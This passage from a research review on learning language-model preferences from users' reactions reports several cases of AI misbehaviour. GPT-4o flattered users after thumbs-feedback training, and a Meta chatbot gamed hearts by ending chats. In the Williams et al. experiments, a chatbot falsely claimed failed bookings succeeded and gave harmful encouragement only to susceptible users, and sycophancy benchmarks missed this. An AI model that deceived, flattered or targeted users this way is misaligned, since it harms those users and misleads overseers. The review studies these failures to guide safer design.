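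Unstable judgements must account for some of the problem. The small chatbot retest described earlier implied that even a perfect model of a person would predict only about 80% of their choices. Within a single round, PRISM-X participants gave their highest rating and their top rank to different models almost a third of the time. This kind of noise hurts a personal model more than a pooled one. But the best models of Community Alignment choices reach about 70%, so if the limit is near 80%, there is still room for improvement.

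Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap in PRISM-X was narrow partly because a pooled model can already infer people's preferences from their prompts. The results from EpiPersona also suggest that preferences depend on the topic. When a new conversation didn't resemble a person's earlier ones, accuracy in predicting their choices fell by about 4 points for EpiPersona and by 14 and 18 points for two rival methods. The rival methods had therefore often learned preferences that were tied to a topic. To measure how much prompts reveal about preferences, researchers would need many people to judge answers to the same prompts, which PRISM's design doesn't allow.

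There is direct evidence that people also agree. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a separate pooled model to each. The model from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own model (67.0% versus 67.2%). This shows that the two halves share the same average taste, but not that their members are alike, since each half could contain the same mixture of people who disagree. But if strong disagreements of a simple kind were common, the personal weights should have picked them up, as they did when the researchers planted some.

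The type of question probably matters too. In DICES, each person decides whether a single conversation is toxic, and people differ in how easily they say yes. A model can learn a person's threshold from a handful of past ratings. That threshold matters less when people choose between two responses, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. This would explain why past ratings helped so much with toxicity while personal weights didn't help with chatbot preferences. It may also be why participant IDs helped some of the eye-tracking models, which had to predict "yes", "no" or "unclear". On this evidence, personal data is more likely to be worth collecting for setting how strict a content filter should be for someone than for choosing between two competent responses.

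## What are the risks of learning from each user's reactions?

Personal data may improve a system's predictions only slightly, but companies still have a strong reason to learn from users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect. A reaction shows what held someone's attention or pleased them at that moment, but they might not approve of it after thinking it over. If someone who wants blunt criticism clicks thumbs-up on praise, a system that learns from the click will give them less criticism.

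Explicit feedback has this problem as well as implicit feedback. A user means a thumbs-up as a judgement, but may give it on impulse.

### Evidence from recommendation systems

Social media companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting, or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

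The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown, and they also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order, judged the emotions in each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's selection differed from the newest tweets.

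| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Across all topics, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement gives some information about what people want and was misleading mainly about politics.

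Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed can therefore become one-sided even when it follows people's stated preferences. The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this effect, since it might have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

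*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment that compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. Each of 1,508 users of the film site MovieLens received one of six recommendation systems at random and used it for at least a month. One system predicted how many stars a user would give a film. Another predicted whether the user would take a positive action, such as opening the film's page, adding it to a wish list or rating it highly. A third combined the two predictions.

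| Measure | Predicted ratings | Predicted actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive actions, but negative ones, such as low ratings and clicks on "not interested", rose even faster. Users also browsed many more pages, and across the experiment those who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. A company that counted only page views would have considered the result a large success. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the systems, but each had only about 60 answers to the satisfaction question, too few to rule out a moderate difference. High ratings counted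 as positive actions, so the comparison isn't purely between explicit and implicit feedback.

### Thumbs and hearts as training signals

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

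The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no test of each change on its own, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown.

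OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. The user trial was a weak check on the new training signal, because a model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

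In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. One of the MovieLens systems learned from whether users came back within a week. It didn't significantly increase return visits, and users tended to find its recommendations less accurate. People may also return to a system out of habit.

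Meta tested a similar signal more systematically. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users can give the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart model a different weight in each of three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot and tested all three on real users.

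| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The chatbot gained them by becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one example, a chatbot optimised for hearts answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the chat.

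The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues describe the method as maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The version with the lower weight supports their approach better, since it lost little helpfulness and didn't say goodbye repeatedly.

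In both companies' accounts, the older reward signals kept the models from adapting even further to users' reactions. Meta's helpfulness and safety models had learned from expert raters who followed guidelines, so the vetted samples that Werner and colleagues criticise limited how far training pushed the chatbot towards responses that earned hearts.

### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI and Meta each trained one model for everybody. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model can tell users apart. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

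In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the tool, and they gave poor feedback when told about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to continue. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them.

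A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that sound advice earns 1 point from ordinary users and 0 from susceptible ones, and that harmful encouragement earns the reverse. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can earn at most

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

A chatbot that tells the groups apart gets a reward of 1.00. Only a system that targets susceptible people can get the last 2% of that reward, so training pushes the chatbot to target them. Mathematically, this is the same process that lets a system learn that one user likes short answers and another likes long ones.

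Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. Although this stopped the chatbot from lying in the booking setting, it also made the chatbot better at steering users away from booking.

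These results show that targeting can arise, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn approval, and their simulated users may be easier to figure out than real people. The background information for susceptible users also included hints that they were gullible, although the effect persisted without those hints.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the outside rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Personal context about each user would make a system's predictions more accurate, but it would also remove this protection.

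### Do real users approve of answers that harm them?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones in which Claude could leave people with false beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

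The team also examined over 500,000 user-rated interactions. Those with a moderate or severe potential for harm of this sort received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had already acted on the AI's advice or value judgements. Many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and later said "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false.

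This is the most direct evidence that approval and endorsement can differ, but it has limits. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. In a separate test, the researchers used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Using a broader standard therefore avoided the bias in the raw thumbs data but didn't correct the behaviour.

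*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the effects of flattery, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Compared with the other group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, found the same pattern with larger effects on their judgement. In the invented conflicts, other people thought the user was wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some participants in the first experiment may have had good reason not to apologise.

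Users also disagree about whether validation is harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT. About 9% raised serious concerns, such as support for delusional statements, but others valued the validation as emotional support. A developer who removed all warmth would override the second group's preferences.

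For this reason, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. It first looks for a preference for agreement in three feedback datasets. The figures show how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

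| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it often appeared when the user was right. Visitors who voted on Chatbot Arena favored agreement with invalid claims much more than the recruited raters for the other two datasets did. The prompts and answers also differed across the datasets, so differences between the raters may not fully explain the gap.

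Personal information had a clearer effect. The researchers gave 14 models a message designed to invite agreement from a particular fictional user, alone or after a one-paragraph profile of that user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the match and not just to the extra text.

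In this test, information about the user was enough to make a model more agreeable, without any training on the user's reactions. In PRISM-X, sycophancy rose after training on people's ratings, which suggests that such training can also cause it. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues used artificial profiles and messages written to provoke the problem, so the increase in everyday use could be much smaller. Results also varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can largely prevent it.

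### What else do gaze, faces and brain signals reveal?

People decide what to disclose when they rate an answer, but they have much less control over their eyes, face or brain activity. These signals also carry information that the developer doesn't need. In the study by Kollenda and colleagues, people's viewing habits were stable enough to help match them to their own descriptions of other scenes, so a gaze record could help someone recognise the same person elsewhere. Eye movements also change with tiredness and with reading difficulties such as dyslexia. A webcam can capture the user's home and family, and doctors diagnose epilepsy using electrodes like those in brain-signal experiments.

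A developer can reduce the risk by processing the recording on the user's device and sending only a summary, such as the time spent on each answer. Such a summary would be enough for some of the features in the IFLLM experiment and would reveal much less than video.

The European Union's AI Act adds specific rules to general data protection law. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?* discusses this definition. The Act's introductory text lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions, but leaves out physical states.

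An amendment to the law, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It delayed some duties but left the existing bans in place. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
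| Ban on sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Stricter duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's guidance on the Act describes the two bans. Where emotion recognition isn't banned, it is always high-risk, according to William Fry's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*. The amendment sets the later date for these stricter duties, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the uses it covers. Whoever deploys the system must inform people, and a section of the European Commission's July guidelines (2026) covers this duty.

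How these rules apply to preference learning depends on what a system infers. A program that reads satisfaction from a user's face fits the definition well. One that uses gaze to predict which of two answers someone will choose is harder to classify, because a preference isn't obviously an emotion or an intention. A system that learns only from users' messages falls outside the definition, because written messages aren't biometric data.

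The workplace ban could matter most for paid raters. A company that monitored their faces for signs of pleasure or annoyance would risk breaking the ban, even if it only wanted better training labels.

### Which standards should everyone share?

If learning from users' reactions can lead a system away from what those users would endorse, some of its standards have to come from elsewhere. In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-tier framework called personalisation within bounds. National and international rules set the outer limits, the organisation providing the system can add its own, and users can adapt the system within those limits. A user could then choose whether the system gives blunt or gentle criticism, but could not set it to help make a poison.

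One argument for shared limits is that answers affect other people. Someone may want help to harass a former partner, but their satisfaction with the help doesn't mean a chatbot should provide it. Another argument is that shared rules are easier to check. Testers can examine one standard thoroughly, but they can miss a fault that appears only with certain users, as they did with the therapy chatbot.

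The Twitter audit includes a small example of how the tiers could work together. Milli and colleagues tried a version of the stated-preference ranking that used a shared standard only to break ties. Among tweets that a user had rated equally, it favoured those without hostility towards a political out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

One objection to shared limits is that they also come from particular people. Laws have some claim to represent a population, but a company's rules usually reflect the views of its staff and chosen raters, so Coyne's point about raters' authority applies to those rules too. A pooled standard of acceptable behaviour can suppress minority views, just as a pooled reward model can.

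Written principles can also encourage the flattery they are meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model turn values such as supportiveness into scoring instructions for an AI judge. For supportiveness, these rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team trained a small Llama model on 20 such values, and on an opposite version of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values and 36.9% with their opposites, against 37.9% with neutral instructions. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose values likely to produce it. But a company could adopt "be supportive" as a rule for everyone without intending to reward flattery.

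The reply is stronger against some limits than others. Almost any sample of people would forbid help with a mass poisoning, so it matters little who was asked. Samples differ much more on crude jokes or political bluntness, where a company has less reason to impose one answer. This favours setting a few shared limits on serious harm and giving users wide freedom within them.

The leading developers' published rules broadly follow this pattern. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, contains a short list of absolute prohibitions. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly separates rules that no user can override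 from defaults that users can change, and it discourages sycophancy.

These arrangements are easiest to apply when users state what they want. They are harder to apply to preferences inferred from clicks or gaze, because users may not know what the system has inferred and so can't correct it. An editable profile, like the one suggested earlier for new users, would let people reject inferred preferences they don't endorse.
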